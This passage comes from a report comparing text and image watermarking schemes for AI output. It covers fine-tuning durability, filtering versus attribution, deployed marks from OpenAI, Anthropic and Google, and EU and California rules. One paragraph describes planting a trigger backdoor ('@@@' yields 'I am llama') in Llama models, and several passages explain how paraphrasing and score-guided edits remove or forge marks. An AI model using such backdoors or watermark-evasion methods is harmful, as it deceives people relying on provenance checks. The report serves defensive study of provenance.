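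Compression and pruning barely weaken the mark because both are meant to leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The merge is a harsher test than most users would create, since they would not have the private original. Fine-tuning weakens the mark most. Ordinary text contains favoured tokens only as often as chance predicts, so training on it removes the model's preference for them. Xue and colleagues confirmed this by fine-tuning a marked model on marked text, which preserved the mark, and on text with the preference reversed, which quickly removed it.

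They also trained OpenMark to resist changes in that direction, with limited success. After 300 steps of fine-tuning on maths, the detector still found 43% of passages at a 1% false positive rate, and after 1,500 steps it found 17%. For the imitated green list, detection fell to 20% and then 8%.

The subject of the fine-tuning matters as much as its length. The maths rows in the table come from tests on general web text, and Gloaguen and colleagues found that the mark weakened more in maths text. OpenStamp shows the same pattern after instruction tuning, which turns a base model into one that answers requests. On Llama 2 7B, at a 1% false positive rate, the detector still found every news passage but only 70% of answers to instructions. On Mistral 7B, it found 45% of answers. Most people use such a model to write answers, so the news result is a poor guide to how much marked text would reach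 the web.

Shekhar and colleagues tested OpenStamp on 64-token passages, counting a passage as marked only if it was at least 100 times more likely under the marked model. Fine-tuning with LoRA on about two million tokens of web text lowered detection from 95% to 29% on Llama 2 7B and from 85% to 12% on Mistral 7B. The mark was still there because they had kept the final layer fixed, but the rest of the model had changed and now gave less probability to the words that the mark favoured.

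The scores still separated the fine-tuned models' text from the original models' text fairly well. Assuming the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a threshold with 10% false positives would find about 93% of the Llama passages and 79% of the Mistral ones. A training-data filter could therefore recover much of the loss by lowering its threshold, but an investigator could not. Shekhar and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the miss rate after a model has changed, but it was 100% in every case and so guarantees nothing.

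*Mark Your LLM* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested longer training. Before this training, a typical text from a Llama 2 7B model that had learned to imitate a green-list watermark had a p-value of about 3 in 10 billion. Continued pretraining of all weights on a million web documents raised the p-value to 0.3, which is no evidence of a watermark. Instruction tuning raised it to 0.008 when all weights were trained and to 4 in 10 million with LoRA. The watermark may therefore stay strong in a model adapted with LoRA, but a company that retrains the model thoroughly will remove it even without intending to.

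Developers can make the mark last longer by training on more marked text. Gloaguen and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small older model, to imitate a green list on about 9 billion tokens, over 200 times the usual amount. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detector found 63% of passages at a 1% false positive rate, against 47% with the usual amount. A model that learned the mark from the start of training kept it better through maths fine-tuning, with 91% detection against 48%, but did slightly worse on web text, at 57%. Training a large model this way would be expensive, and prolonged fine-tuning would still remove much of the mark.

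### How much a filter would gain

If a model's weights contain a watermark, people who download the model and run it unmodified will produce marked text by default, and most of them have no reason to remove the mark. This helps with filtering, but how much it helps depends on how many developers mark their models and how many users leave the mark in place.

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 recent web documents, of which people wrote 500, closed models 300 and open models 200. These numbers are invented. If half of the open-model documents come from models released with a watermark in their weights, and 60% of those documents still carry it, the sample has 60 documents with such a watermark.

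A detector that finds 90% of them at a 1% false positive rate, roughly OpenMark's result on an unmodified model, would remove 54, along with 5 human documents and 4 other AI documents. This would increase the effective sample size, as measured earlier, by about 5%. Removing all 200 open-model documents and nothing else would increase it by 25%. If every open model had a mark and no user weakened it, the same detector would increase the effective sample size by about 21%.

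A looser threshold, with 10% false positives, might find 59 of the 60 marked documents, but it would also delete 50 human-written ones and leave the data worth about 4% less than before. The lenient filter recommended for heavily marked data is therefore a bad choice when the mark is strong and rare. The choice is harder after fine-tuning has weakened the mark, because a threshold loose enough to detect it also removes more human text.

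Filtering with GaussMark or OpenStamp would also be expensive, because their detectors have to run a language model over every document. For a 7-billion-parameter model and a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, that takes about 1.4 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, or roughly 100,000 hours on a modern AI chip. At two dollars an hour, the scan costs $200,000 for one marked model, compared with about $140 for a detector that only hashes tokens. Because the original weights have to stay private, the model's developer would have to do the scanning or supply protected hardware.

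An imitated green list is less durable than OpenStamp, but it is a better choice for filtering because its detector needs only the text, the tokenizer and the key. Developers could also run OpenStamp's detector on samples from large websites instead of scanning every page.

### Why attribution gains less

The 60 marked documents in the example come from people who left the default in place. Someone planning a smear campaign can choose a model without a mark, and the unmarked models already on people's computers will remain available whatever future developers do. Retraining also takes little compute. By a rough count, the two million tokens of fine-tuning in the OpenStamp test would take a modern AI chip a few minutes. The fine-tuning didn't make the models worse at predicting text, and their perplexity fell by 5 to 9%.

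Even when the mark survives, it points only to a model, not to the person who used it. If the false report about the clinic carries the mark of an open-weight model, the newspaper learns that this model, or a model derived from it, probably helped write the report. Thousands of people may have downloaded the same file, and the developer has no user accounts or logs to search. The person responsible may also have used a version that somebody else had fine-tuned.

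The mark can still distinguish one marked model from another. Xue and colleagues put a different OpenMark pattern into each of three models, and each detector flagged 91 to 92% of its own model's text and at most 1.3% of the others'. But they set the threshold from a sample of human texts, and this method would need millions of texts to support a false positive rate of one in a million. GaussMark's exact test is better suited to that rate. By a bell-curve approximation, the MarkTune version would detect about 27% of 200-token passages from Qwen3-4B and 37% from Llama 2 7B at that rate, as long as nobody had changed the model.

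Anyone with an open model's weights can prompt or retrain it to write something vicious, and the text may carry a genuine mark, so forgery needs no skill. For this reason, Gloaguen and colleagues don't treat forgery as a central problem for open models. The mark cannot show that the developer allowed the harmful use or could have prevented it.

Weight marks are more useful for some narrower forms of attribution. A developer that licenses its weights to a few named customers could give each one a copy with a different key, then trace text to the customer whose copy produced it. Two customers could weaken this by averaging the weights of their copies, which roughly halves each key's signal.

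The other use is identifying the model behind an online service. *Mark Your LLM* describes a test that pools many texts from the service. The test still gave overwhelming evidence after instruction tuning, but continued pretraining of all weights defeated it too. The researchers also tried a backdoor, training Llama models to reply "I am llama" when a prompt contained "@@@". After the same pretraining, the backdoor still gave evidence beyond any reasonable doubt. The response probably survives because ordinary training data almost never contain the trigger. But a backdoor leaves no trace in normal output, so it can expose a company that has copied a model but can't help identify a text found on the web.

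### The rules for open models

The EU AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its requirements, but not from the marking duty in Article 50. That duty falls on whoever provides the AI system, so a company that builds a chatbot on an open model has to mark the chatbot's output, and can do so during sampling.

The first draft of the EU's Code of Practice proposed that developers of open-weight models encode marks in the weights. The final text only encourages marking at the level of the model, and asks open-source providers to tell users not to remove metadata. Such a notice might help keep signed records attached to images, but it does little for text, which usually has no metadata. The softer wording is understandable, because fine-tuning easily removes the marks tested so far and a strict duty would have required developers to promise durability that nobody can yet provide.

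Under California's AI Transparency Act, a large provider that licenses an AI system must contractually require the licensee to keep the system able to add the hidden disclosures that the Act mandates. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. This works for identifiable business customers under contract, but when anyone can download a model, the provider may never learn who changed it, and revoking the licence doesn't delete the file.

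Under a 2025 amendment, platforms that offer model weights or source code for download must not, from 1 January 2027, knowingly make available a generative system that doesn't place the required disclosures. This could have more effect than the licensing rule, because a few large platforms distribute most open models. Hugging Face alone hosted almost 200,000 language models by early 2025, according to Gloaguen and colleagues, many of them modified versions of other models. A platform can't easily test them all, and it has little reason to try because the rule covers only knowing violations. The Act also doesn't appear to require that the disclosure be in the weights, so a separate marking step that users can delete might be enough. The disclosure rules don't cover text, so they give developers of open language models no reason to adopt OpenStamp or GaussMark.

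Developers have reason to hesitate because a mark can reduce quality, and users can compare open models directly. Xue and colleagues found almost no loss on four standard benchmarks, but an agent built on a marked Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.4% of its accuracy. Researchers testing weight marks used Llama, Mistral, Qwen and similar models, and had to add the marks themselves. None reports finding a mark that the model's developer had added. A developer could mark a release without announcing it, but then nobody else could use the mark to filter training data.

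## Judging the schemes in use against both purposes

Companies that run their own models can mark text as they generate it, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI now do so. But a mark that helps a developer filter AI text out of a web crawl may not help a newspaper trace a false report to its source.

### A procedure, tried on OpenAI's mark

An assessor can take any scheme through the same steps:

1. Write down the claim that the mark has to support. "This page is probably AI text, so give it less weight" is a claim for a filter. An investigator might want to show that a company's model helped write a report, or that a particular account asked for it, which takes different evidence.
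2. Fix the type of content and its length.
3. Fix the false positive rate. A developer with a heavily contaminated corpus might accept 10%, and an investigator one in a million.
4. List the changes that the mark has to survive.
5. Find the detection rate under those conditions and multiply it by the coverage, which is the share of the provider's output that carries the mark at all.
6. Check what message the mark carries, who may run the detector, and whether other models could have inherited the mark.

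OpenAI published detection rates for its text watermark, textGrain, when it announced the mark in October 2026. Rijo reports that, at a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. After a quarter of the words were changed, it found 17%.

A developer or investigator who uses a different threshold has to convert these rates. Under the same bell-curve approximation, a detection rate of 95% means the average marked score is 3.97 standard deviations above the average unmarked one, so only 22% of marked passages reach an investigator's threshold of 4.75.

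| textGrain, by OpenAI's figures | 10% false positives (filter) | 1% (published) | One in a million (attribution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 97% | 80% | 6% |
| 400 tokens | Over 99% | 95% | 22% |
| After a quarter of the words changed | 54% | 17% | About 0.04% |

These are good numbers for a filter. In a corpus of 10% human text and 90% marked 400-token documents, a filter with a 10% false positive rate would multiply the effective amount of human text by 8.7, compared with 4.5 for the mark in the Gemma test. A filter with a 5% false positive rate would do equally well, so a developer with a stronger mark could discard less human writing. If people had changed a quarter of the words in every marked document, the multiplier would drop to 1.6.

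Limited coverage undermines the result. OpenAI marks text from ChatGPT and from Codex, its coding tool, only for eligible users in the EU. Business customers using OpenAI's programming interface (API) can turn the mark on anywhere, but it is off by default. If a fifth of OpenAI's text carried the mark, the detector would find 19% of OpenAI's 400-token texts at a 1% false positive rate. Even if OpenAI's models had written all the AI text in the corpus, the filter's gain would be about 1.2.

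For the newspaper, an unedited 400-token report from a marked ChatGPT account would have roughly a one in five chance of passing the strict threshold. A positive result would point to OpenAI but would not identify the user. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, points out that it also doesn't establish who wrote the text or how much people edited it.

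The detection rates come from OpenAI's own tests on a favourable subject. The company says its detector did substantially worse on mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. It also says textGrain matched or beat the other marks it tried, including SynthID-Text, but it published no figures for that comparison. OpenAI's 95% can't be compared directly with the 59% in the Gemma test, because the models and texts were different. OpenAI plans to release the technology as open source, which would let others run the comparison.

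### Claude's text watermark

By contrast, Claude's watermark has wide coverage but no published detection rate. Anthropic applies a version of SynthID-Text worldwide, in its own apps, its API and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and users can't turn it off. Anthropic says it applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it to one region.

The law gave providers extra time for systems already on the market, until 2 December 2026 according to Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*. Anthropic now lists 19 models with text marks, some much older than the law's starting date. Six of the older ones, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not carry the mark reliably when a customer changes the sampling temperature or the top_p and top_k settings, which restrict sampling to the most likely tokens.

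Most people who chat with Claude never see those settings. Customers who generate text in bulk through the API probably change them more often, and bulk text is the most important text for a filter to catch. So a developer can't assume that text from these six models is marked, even if the date fits.

If Claude's mark performed like the one in the Gemma test, full coverage would let a detector find 59% of 400-token texts at a 1% false positive rate. That is three times the 19% in the textGrain example, even though Claude's mark would be much harder to detect in any one text. But nobody outside Anthropic can say whether the comparison with the Gemma test holds. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the company would have to disclose which setting of SynthID-Text it runs, how strong the mark is, and whether the software switches it off when the model has little choice of words.

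Anthropic says that its software doesn't apply the watermark where the output has to be exact, and that code generally contains less of it than other text, though comments inside the code can carry some. This could mean that the watermark key can't affect the choice of token when only one is plausible. Anthropic could also have set a cutoff that leaves some text unmarked even where a few alternatives exist. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a provider has good reason to set one, since a watermark in code risks errors and is barely detectable anyway. Either way, a developer can't rely on the watermark to find Claude's code.

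An investigator can use the mark to support only the claim that Claude took part, because it can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. The mark is also poor evidence that a publisher broke the labelling rules. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, notes that the mark can appear in text that Claude only proofread, which the Act exempts, and that a publisher can run an article written entirely by AI without a label if it has gone through human review or editorial control. A long document with many corrections could therefore test positive without anyone having done anything wrong.

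On the last step of the procedure, Anthropic says the mark carries no account number, and the company restricts access to the detector. An inherited mark would probably be too faint to detect in one email or post.

### Gemini's text watermark

Google's mark is the oldest of the three and the best documented, since Dathathri and colleagues published the method and Google released the code.

The published evidence is mostly about quality. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Google itself ran the live trial on 20 million answers, reported only totals, and used the non-distortionary setting, which is designed to leave quality unchanged. The trial is good evidence that Google's engineers implemented the method properly, but it did not measure how often the detector finds a Gemini text after someone has posted, trimmed or translated it.

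An assessor could use the Gemma results to estimate how well detection works, as with Claude, but this would only be a guess, because Google may use a stronger setting or a better detector than that test did, or may leave predictable text unmarked.

For now, the watermark is of limited use for both purposes because outsiders have no detector. Google can use it to keep Gemini's text out of its own training data, and police could ask Google to test a document. A rival developer or a newspaper does not benefit from it, however well it works.

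### SynthID in images, audio and video

Google also uses the name SynthID for its watermarks in other media, which work on pixels and sound and have little in common with the text method. OpenAI uses the image and audio versions alongside signed C2PA metadata, so that a watermark remains if a screenshot or file conversion strips the metadata.

OpenAI describes the mark as durable through changes such as screenshots, but it warns on its help page that compression, cropping, noise and format conversion can all degrade a mark, and that an audio clip may be too short to test. OpenAI's announcement of the marks gives no detection rate for any of these cases, so an assessor should treat the durability as an unverified claim.

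Outsiders can easily test these marks, unlike the text marks, because OpenAI's checker is public. A newspaper could generate 1,000 pictures, upload them to the sites where its readers share photographs, download them again and count how many still test positive. To look for false positives, it could check 1,000 photographs taken before image generators existed. If none tested positive, the newspaper could be 95% confident that the false positive rate was below 0.3%, which is more than low enough for a filter. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would take three million photographs, so OpenAI or Google would need to run that test.

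This is the most useful deployment so far for filtering. A developer can build OpenAI's checker into its own software and label the images it finds, but would need a separate check for Google's images.

For attribution, a positive result identifies the company, which a shared mark with one common key could not do. It doesn't show who made the picture or why. A negative result doesn't rule out OpenAI's models, and the checker reports no conclusion when it finds nothing.

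The risk that a model will inherit a watermark from its training data is a bigger worry for images than for text, and nobody can predict from the experiments on other image marks how SynthID would behave. If it passed to other models as readily as BitMark does, a fake photograph from a small generator that adds no watermark of its own could test positive as OpenAI's. Google or OpenAI could find out by training a generator on marked pictures and running the detector on its output. An investigator should ask for that result before relying on the mark.

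### Detectors that need no mark

Some companies sell detectors that look for traits typical of AI writing instead of a watermark. Anthropic gives the example of Pangram, whose software doesn't need a provider's key. Such detectors learn from examples of human and machine text, or measure how predictable each word is to a language model.

Detectors that judge text by its style have a mixed record. OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023 because of low accuracy. People can evade these tools by paraphrasing a text or asking the chatbot for a different style. Nemecek and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which detectors flagged non-native writers of English unusually often, because a smaller vocabulary looks predictable. These findings are about older tools, and current ones may be better. Style also changes with each new model, so a test from last year is weak evidence of how well a detector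 works on text from newer models.

A developer still shouldn't dismiss classifiers. It can run one on its own computers without anyone's permission, and the classifier can catch text from old models, open models and providers that share no detector. In the earlier example, where the corpus was 10% human and half of the AI text had no mark that the developer could check, a watermark filter with 10% false positives gained only 1.5. With the same false positive rate, a classifier would gain 3.0 if it caught 80% of all AI text, and would match the watermark filter if it caught only half.

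Those rates are invented, and an average doesn't show which writers the errors affect. A keyed detector makes most of its mistakes at random, but a classifier makes them on people who write in a certain way. The main danger is that a filter built on a classifier could remove much of the plain or second-language English from a corpus while its overall error rate looked acceptable.

An investigator should not use a classifier as proof. It can't be used to identify a provider, so it doesn't support even the weakest attribution claim. Classifiers also have no equivalent of testing a disputed text under unused keys, which is the best check on whether a watermark match is due to chance. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the same classifier will keep flagging a student who writes plainly.

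The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* takes a similar view. It calls these methods forensic detection, for finding content that has lost its marks, and leaves them optional. When the code was published, its drafters did not consider the methods mature enough to meet the law's requirements.

### What the EU Code asks for

Measure 1.1 of the Code requires two layers of marking, signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, for images, audio, video and text in files that can hold metadata. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. The Code sets this threshold even though it accepts that marks are less reliable at that length than in very long text. Providers may add logging or fingerprinting, which store a record of the output for later comparison, but neither is sufficient by itself.

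Measures 3.1 to 3.3 cover effectiveness, reliability and robustness. A study for the European Commission (2026) explains what these terms mean for text. Effectiveness is how well a technique tells AI text from human text. Reliability covers how consistently it works across different kinds of text and how hard the mark is to learn and forge. Robustness includes resilience to editing.

The Code attaches no numerical thresholds to any of them. Under Measure 4.2, until recognised benchmarks exist, a provider can show compliance with its own documented tests, which the authorities may review. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, attributes this to setting out duties before common standards exist. At 200 tokens, where the duty begins, the Gemma test detected 39% of marked passages and OpenAI reports 80%, but the Code doesn't specify whether either figure is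 enough.

The lack of numbers matters more because the stated purpose doesn't make clear which errors to avoid. The recitals name misinformation, manipulation, fraud, impersonation and the deception of consumers. They don't mention training data or ask for a way to trace users. The Code tells providers to keep privacy-sensitive information out of the metadata unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. Its drafters had in mind a person who comes across a picture or an article and wants to know whether a machine made it.

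This is closer to attribution than to filtering, since each detector checks whether one provider's system produced one item. But it identifies only the provider, and a reader deciding whether to trust an article needs less certainty than an accusation requires. It suits filtering even less, because a provider can meet the Code without letting a competitor scan a corpus.

A standard for filtering would specify the miss rate on ordinary web pages after copying and light editing, at a false positive rate of, say, 10%. It would also require a way to check documents in bulk. A standard for attribution would specify the detection rate at one false positive in a million, and would require tests on millions of human texts, on forged marks, and on models trained on marked output. The same mark could be tested against both standards, but a regulator would learn little about either use from a single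 accuracy figure.

Providers have good reason to sign anyway. Breaking the law's transparency rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, and the European Commission and the EU's AI Board have judged the Code adequate for showing compliance. If they had found it inadequate, the Commission could have imposed binding common rules under Article 50(7).

### What outsiders can check

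Users reacted angrily to Claude's watermark. Some said it would ruin code or secretly identify them. Others contradicted each other, saying either that anyone could remove it or that nobody could escape it. Anthropic answered that the mark has no practical effect on quality, adds no tokens, carries no identifying information and survives light editing.

Nemecek and colleagues argue that outsiders can't verify the objections or most of the assurances. They sort the disputed points by the evidence that would settle each one. Anyone can already look for hidden characters, count tokens, and test the published method on an open model, though that test gives evidence about the method, not about Claude. Testing Claude itself would require answers from the same model with and without the watermark, a detector that reports its score, and the settings Anthropic uses. An independent auditor would have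 to check how the company assigns its keys, but no organization yet exists to accredit such auditors.

This is a fair demand, because most of the evidence would be easy to provide. The provider can produce matched answers by changing a setting, and its detector already computes a score. Publishing the settings wouldn't reveal the key, and paraphrasing attacks work without knowledge of the settings. Scores could help people remove the mark, but Nemecek and colleagues accept that a provider could share scores only with accredited parties.

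An outside test could in some cases tell whether a provider secretly gives each customer a separate key, so Nemecek and colleagues go slightly too far in saying that none could. The test would use sentences that two words would finish equally well, such as Anthropic's example "The weather today was cold and", which could end in "overcast" or "grey". In the published 30-round method, a fixed key makes the model choose the same one of the two words almost every time after the same preceding tokens. Two accounts with the same key would therefore prefer the same word, while accounts with different keys would agree only about half of the time. With different keys, the chance of two accounts agreeing on 20 such sentences would be about one in a million.

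Such a test could expose separate keys, but only an audit could rule them out. The provider might give separate keys only to a few accounts under investigation, or change keys between tests.

The providers' position also has some merit. Anthropic says its internal tests found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's answers, and Google's trial was far larger than any outside group could run. A free public text detector, which OpenAI has so far declined to offer, would let people make accusations on weak evidence. Critics may also misinterpret the details a company publishes about its watermark. But none of these is a reason not to give matched answers to a few independent researchers.

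In 2024 OpenAI decided not to release a text watermark described in internal documents as "99.9% effective", according to Search Engine Journal's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The company said that people could get around it by having another model reword the text. Almost 30% of ChatGPT users surveyed said they would use the service less if it marked their text. BTW Media reports that OpenAI also worried that a mark would discourage non-native speakers from using AI as a writing aid, and that even a low false positive rate would produce many wrong flags at its scale.

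The 99.9% figure shows why the procedure starts with conditions. It has no stated text length, false positive rate or list of edits, so it can't be compared with the 80% that OpenAI now reports for 200 tokens. Both could be right if the older figure described long, unedited texts.

The fall to 17% after a quarter of the words change supports the objection about removal. A legal duty on every provider weakens the commercial objection, at least in Europe, because users can't escape marking by moving to a rival that obeys the law. The concern about non-native speakers is still serious, and better accuracy won't remove it, because the harm comes from people who treat a correct flag as a sign of dishonesty. Someone who relies on a chatbot to write in a second language will produce more marked text than a fluent colleague, and the detector will be right each time it flags that text.

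Better access to detectors would help filtering more than attribution. A developer with a working detector could measure nearly everything it needs without an audit. It could run the detector on 10,000 documents written before chatbots, which would measure a false positive rate of about 10% to within about 0.6 percentage points, and then on marked answers that it had generated and edited itself. An investigator needs millions of texts for the same check, and also has to know who has held the key and what else could have produced the mark, which can't be learned by querying the detector.

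A university group with approved access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's text detector could now do some of this testing by measuring how often the real watermarks survive on ordinary web pages.

### The evidence for each scheme

OpenAI's image and audio marks are the best for filtering, because an outside developer can use them today. Among the text marks, textGrain has the best published detection rates and Claude's has the widest stated coverage, but no developer can yet scan a corpus for either without the provider's agreement. For attribution, the marks can at most provide a lead to a company, and there is no public evidence that any of them has a false positive rate near one in a million.

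In the table, "measured" means that someone has published results and the test conditions. "Claimed" means that the provider asserts the property or describes it without giving a rate, and "unknown" means that the provider has published neither results nor a claim. Where a measurement comes from the open version of SynthID-Text, the deployed watermark could behave differently.

| | Claude text | Gemini text | OpenAI text (textGrain) | SynthID in OpenAI's images and audio | Text classifiers without a mark |
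|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection at a 1% false positive rate | Measured on the open version only | Measured on the open version only | Measured by OpenAI | Claimed, without a rate | Measured on older tools |
| False positives at one in a million | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Survival of editing | Claimed for light edits | Claimed | Measured by OpenAI | Claimed | Measured on older tools, which paraphrasing defeats |
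| Coverage of the provider's output | Claimed: all listed models, with exceptions for six | Claimed | Claimed: EU users, and API customers who opt in | Claimed | Not applicable |
| No information about the user | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed | Not applicable |
| Resistance to forgery | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not applicable |
| Inheritance by other models | Measured on the published method only | Measured on the published method only | Unknown | Unknown | Not applicable |

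## Dividing the work between several marks and records

No watermark now in use serves both purposes well, but a provider can combine a watermark with a second mark, signed metadata or its own records. The table shows four ways to do this.

| Arrangement | What a filter uses | What an investigator uses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mark and secret mark | The open mark | The secret mark | The marks share the text's limited entropy |
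| Zero-bit mark, with an account number in some settings | The presence of the mark | The account number, where there is one | Longer texts, and less privacy for those accounts |
| Watermark and signed metadata | Either one | The metadata, or the watermark if someone has stripped the metadata | The two can disagree, and plain text has only the watermark |
| Watermark and the provider's logs or fingerprints | The watermark | The logs or fingerprints | Storage and privacy |

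### An open key and a secret key

A provider could publish one key for filtering and keep another secret for investigations. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) tests this with TextSeal, which already chooses at random between two keys for each token. On answers of about 360 tokens from Qwen2.5-7B, with a 0.1% false positive rate, detection missed 9.0% of marked texts with the public key alone and 1.7% with both keys.

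When the mark is split between two keys, each key affects only half of the tokens, but the detector has to score all of them. Detecting a single key therefore takes four times as much text as detecting an undivided mark, and detecting both keys together takes twice as much. With the mark from the Gemma test, the open key would find only about half of marked 400-token texts at a 10% false positive rate. The filter's gain in a corpus that is 10% human would fall from 4.5 to 1.5.

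Publishing a key also makes forgery easier. Milis and colleagues changed up to a fifth of the words in human answers of about 220 tokens, guided by the open detector's score for each token. Almost all the altered answers passed the public test. The provider can catch some of these forgeries by comparing the two keys' scores, which should be similar in untouched text. But when the forger aimed for a moderate score, 45% of the answers still passed both the combined test and this comparison.

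An investigator could rely on the secret key alone, because the forger's edits didn't raise its score. But with the mark from the Gemma test, detecting 59% of texts with that key alone would take about 6,000 tokens at a false positive rate of one in a million.

Forgery rarely succeeded when the public detector answered only yes or no. Returning an exact p-value is almost as risky as returning token scores, because an attacker can change one token and see how the p-value changes. Public access made less difference to removal, since rephrasing without a detector already removed the mark from more than 80% of texts. Milis and colleagues conclude that detection could be public. But a provider willing to scan documents for developers can give them a much better filter by leaving the mark undivided.

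### How much two marks weaken each other

Two text marks can also act on the same token. *A Nested Watermark for Large Language Models* (Nagatsuka, Morishita and Sogawa, 2025) puts one green list inside another. The outer list contains half the vocabulary, and the inner list contains half of the outer one. The software favours tokens on the outer list and boosts those on the inner list further. A developer with the first key can detect the outer mark, and an investigator with both keys can also count how many green tokens are on the inner list.

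In texts of up to 300 tokens from Llama 2 7B, the detector missed none of the outer marks and 1.2% of the inner ones at a threshold of z = 4. The marks were strong and lowered the quality of the writing. GPT-4 rated the unmarked text better in 41% of comparisons and the marked text better in 25%.

Marks do worse when different companies add them without coordination. *Lost in Overlap* (2024) reports that when a watermarked model paraphrases text that already carries another model's watermark, the overlap can make both marks harder to detect.

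Images have more room for several marks. *Made to Measure* (2026) describes a test that put three watermarks into each of 100 images, in all six possible orders. Every mark remained readable, but the images had not been compressed or edited. Agarwal, Asnani and Collomosse (2026), in *Signpost Watermarking*, tested pairs of marks on 1,000 images and found that most pairs barely interfered with each other. In the worst pair, the decoder correctly read 99.6% of the bits in the earlier mark, TrustMark-P, before the second mark was added and 72.3% afterward.

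That loss would affect attribution more than filtering. If a mark carries 100 bits and the decoder gets 72 right, a detector given the expected bits can still find the mark, since an unmarked image would match that well only a few times in a million. But with 28 wrong bits, an account or record number would usually be unreadable.

Adding a second mark weakens the first, so a provider should add the mark that carries the identifying number last. But the provider can't control the damage if another company's editing tool later adds its own mark. Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained an open mark to survive under several others, most of which reduced its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

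A second text mark can also show whether someone has edited the text. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a robust mark that survives edits with a fragile one that edits destroy. If the detector finds only the robust mark, it reports tampering. This would warn an investigator that the harmful words might not come from the model, but the two marks again have to share the text's entropy.

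### Measuring a collection without identifying its texts

A provider could also give up attribution and design the mark only for filtering. Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, argue that detailed tracking encourages people to paraphrase marked text, which ruins the mark for everyone. Their mark puts a single weak signal into each response:

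1. The model writes a complete response, and a keyed hash labels it green or red.
2. If the label is green, the software returns the response.
3. If the label is red, the software returns the response with probability e^(−ε), and otherwise has the model write another one. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

With ε = 1, the software accepts a red response 37% of the time. If half of all possible responses are green, about 73% of marked responses will be green, compared with 50% of other texts. A green label therefore raises the odds that the model wrote a text by a factor of only about 1.5, which is far too little to justify accusing anyone.

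The small difference becomes measurable across a whole website. If 560 of 1,000 pages are green, the estimated share of marked pages is (0.56 − 0.50) / 0.23, or about 26%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Han and Hashimoto's typical error was about 11 points in a test on only 100 essays with ε = 2.

This suits a developer who gives less weight to whole websites, as in the sampling method described earlier, but it can't identify individual documents. Generation also takes more compute, because at ε = 1 the model has to write about 1.5 responses for each one it returns. And since the label depends on the whole response, even a small edit might change it.

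### Account numbers for some customers

Some customers may want their texts to be traceable. A bank could ask the provider for its own key so that it can later check whether a letter came from its chatbot. If 1,000 customers had such keys, identifying which customer an output came from would require about 2,400 tokens of text with the mark from the Gemma test.

The filter also has to find texts marked with a customer's key. The ordinary detector misses them if they carry only that key, but adding the common mark weakens both marks. A multi-bit mark with a shared presence signal has a similar drawback.

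The provider gains little by watermarking outputs with an account number only for accounts under suspicion. It can save those accounts' outputs instead, and a saved copy can identify a much shorter text than a watermark can.

### Looking text up in the provider's logs

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) proposed that providers store every output and search the collection when somebody submits a suspicious text. The search returns the most similar stored output, and the text counts as a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The best version used BM25, a standard search-engine formula that gives more weight to rare words.

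They tested this on 300-token answers from GPT2-XL that a second model had heavily paraphrased. At a 1% false positive rate, searching the stored outputs found 97.8% of the paraphrased answers, while a green-list watermark found 55.8%. With 15 million stored outputs, the search found 97.3% of paraphrased book passages and 80.4% of paraphrased Wikipedia passages. It needed about 50 tokens of text to work well, and with 20 tokens it found fewer than a quarter of paraphrases.

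For attribution, a log entry can supply the account and the time, which a zero-bit watermark can't. It can also show what the model wrote. If someone adds a false sentence to a harmless article, an investigator can compare the published version with the log and see that the sentence is missing from the model's answer.

A match still doesn't prove that the model composed the words. Krishna and colleagues point out that a model may recite human text it has memorised, such as the Gettysburg Address, and suggest searching the training data as well. A user may also have pasted in their own article and asked for a spelling check. Similar wording is weaker evidence than identical wording, because two people writing independently about the same event can use similar wording. Unlike a watermark, a similarity search has no formula for its false positive rate, so an investigator should look for long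 identical passages and treat a paraphrase match as a lead.

Storing outputs is a minor obstacle. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT's outputs would take up 5 terabytes a month. At 100 times that volume, a year of logs would fill 6 petabytes, which a large provider could afford. But searching the logs for paraphrases is too slow for filtering. Krishna and colleagues measured one second per search with 15 million outputs. At that speed, one laptop would take more than 300 years to check a corpus of 10 billion documents.

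Privacy is the larger problem. A log of all outputs contains medical questions, business plans and private letters. Even a service that returns only yes or no lets people test whether the model has produced a particular text. Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting searches to trusted users and capping the number of queries. Zhao and colleagues add that investigators would need many companies to cooperate, and that logs can't cover models that people run themselves.

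Under Sub-measure 1.1.3 of the EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, logs and fingerprints are an optional supplement to marks and can't replace them. The records must be limited to outputs, so they wouldn't show that a user had pasted in the original. Each provider must also let users control what it logs and how long it keeps the records, so someone planning a smear campaign might turn logging off. Providers must delete each record once it has served its purpose.

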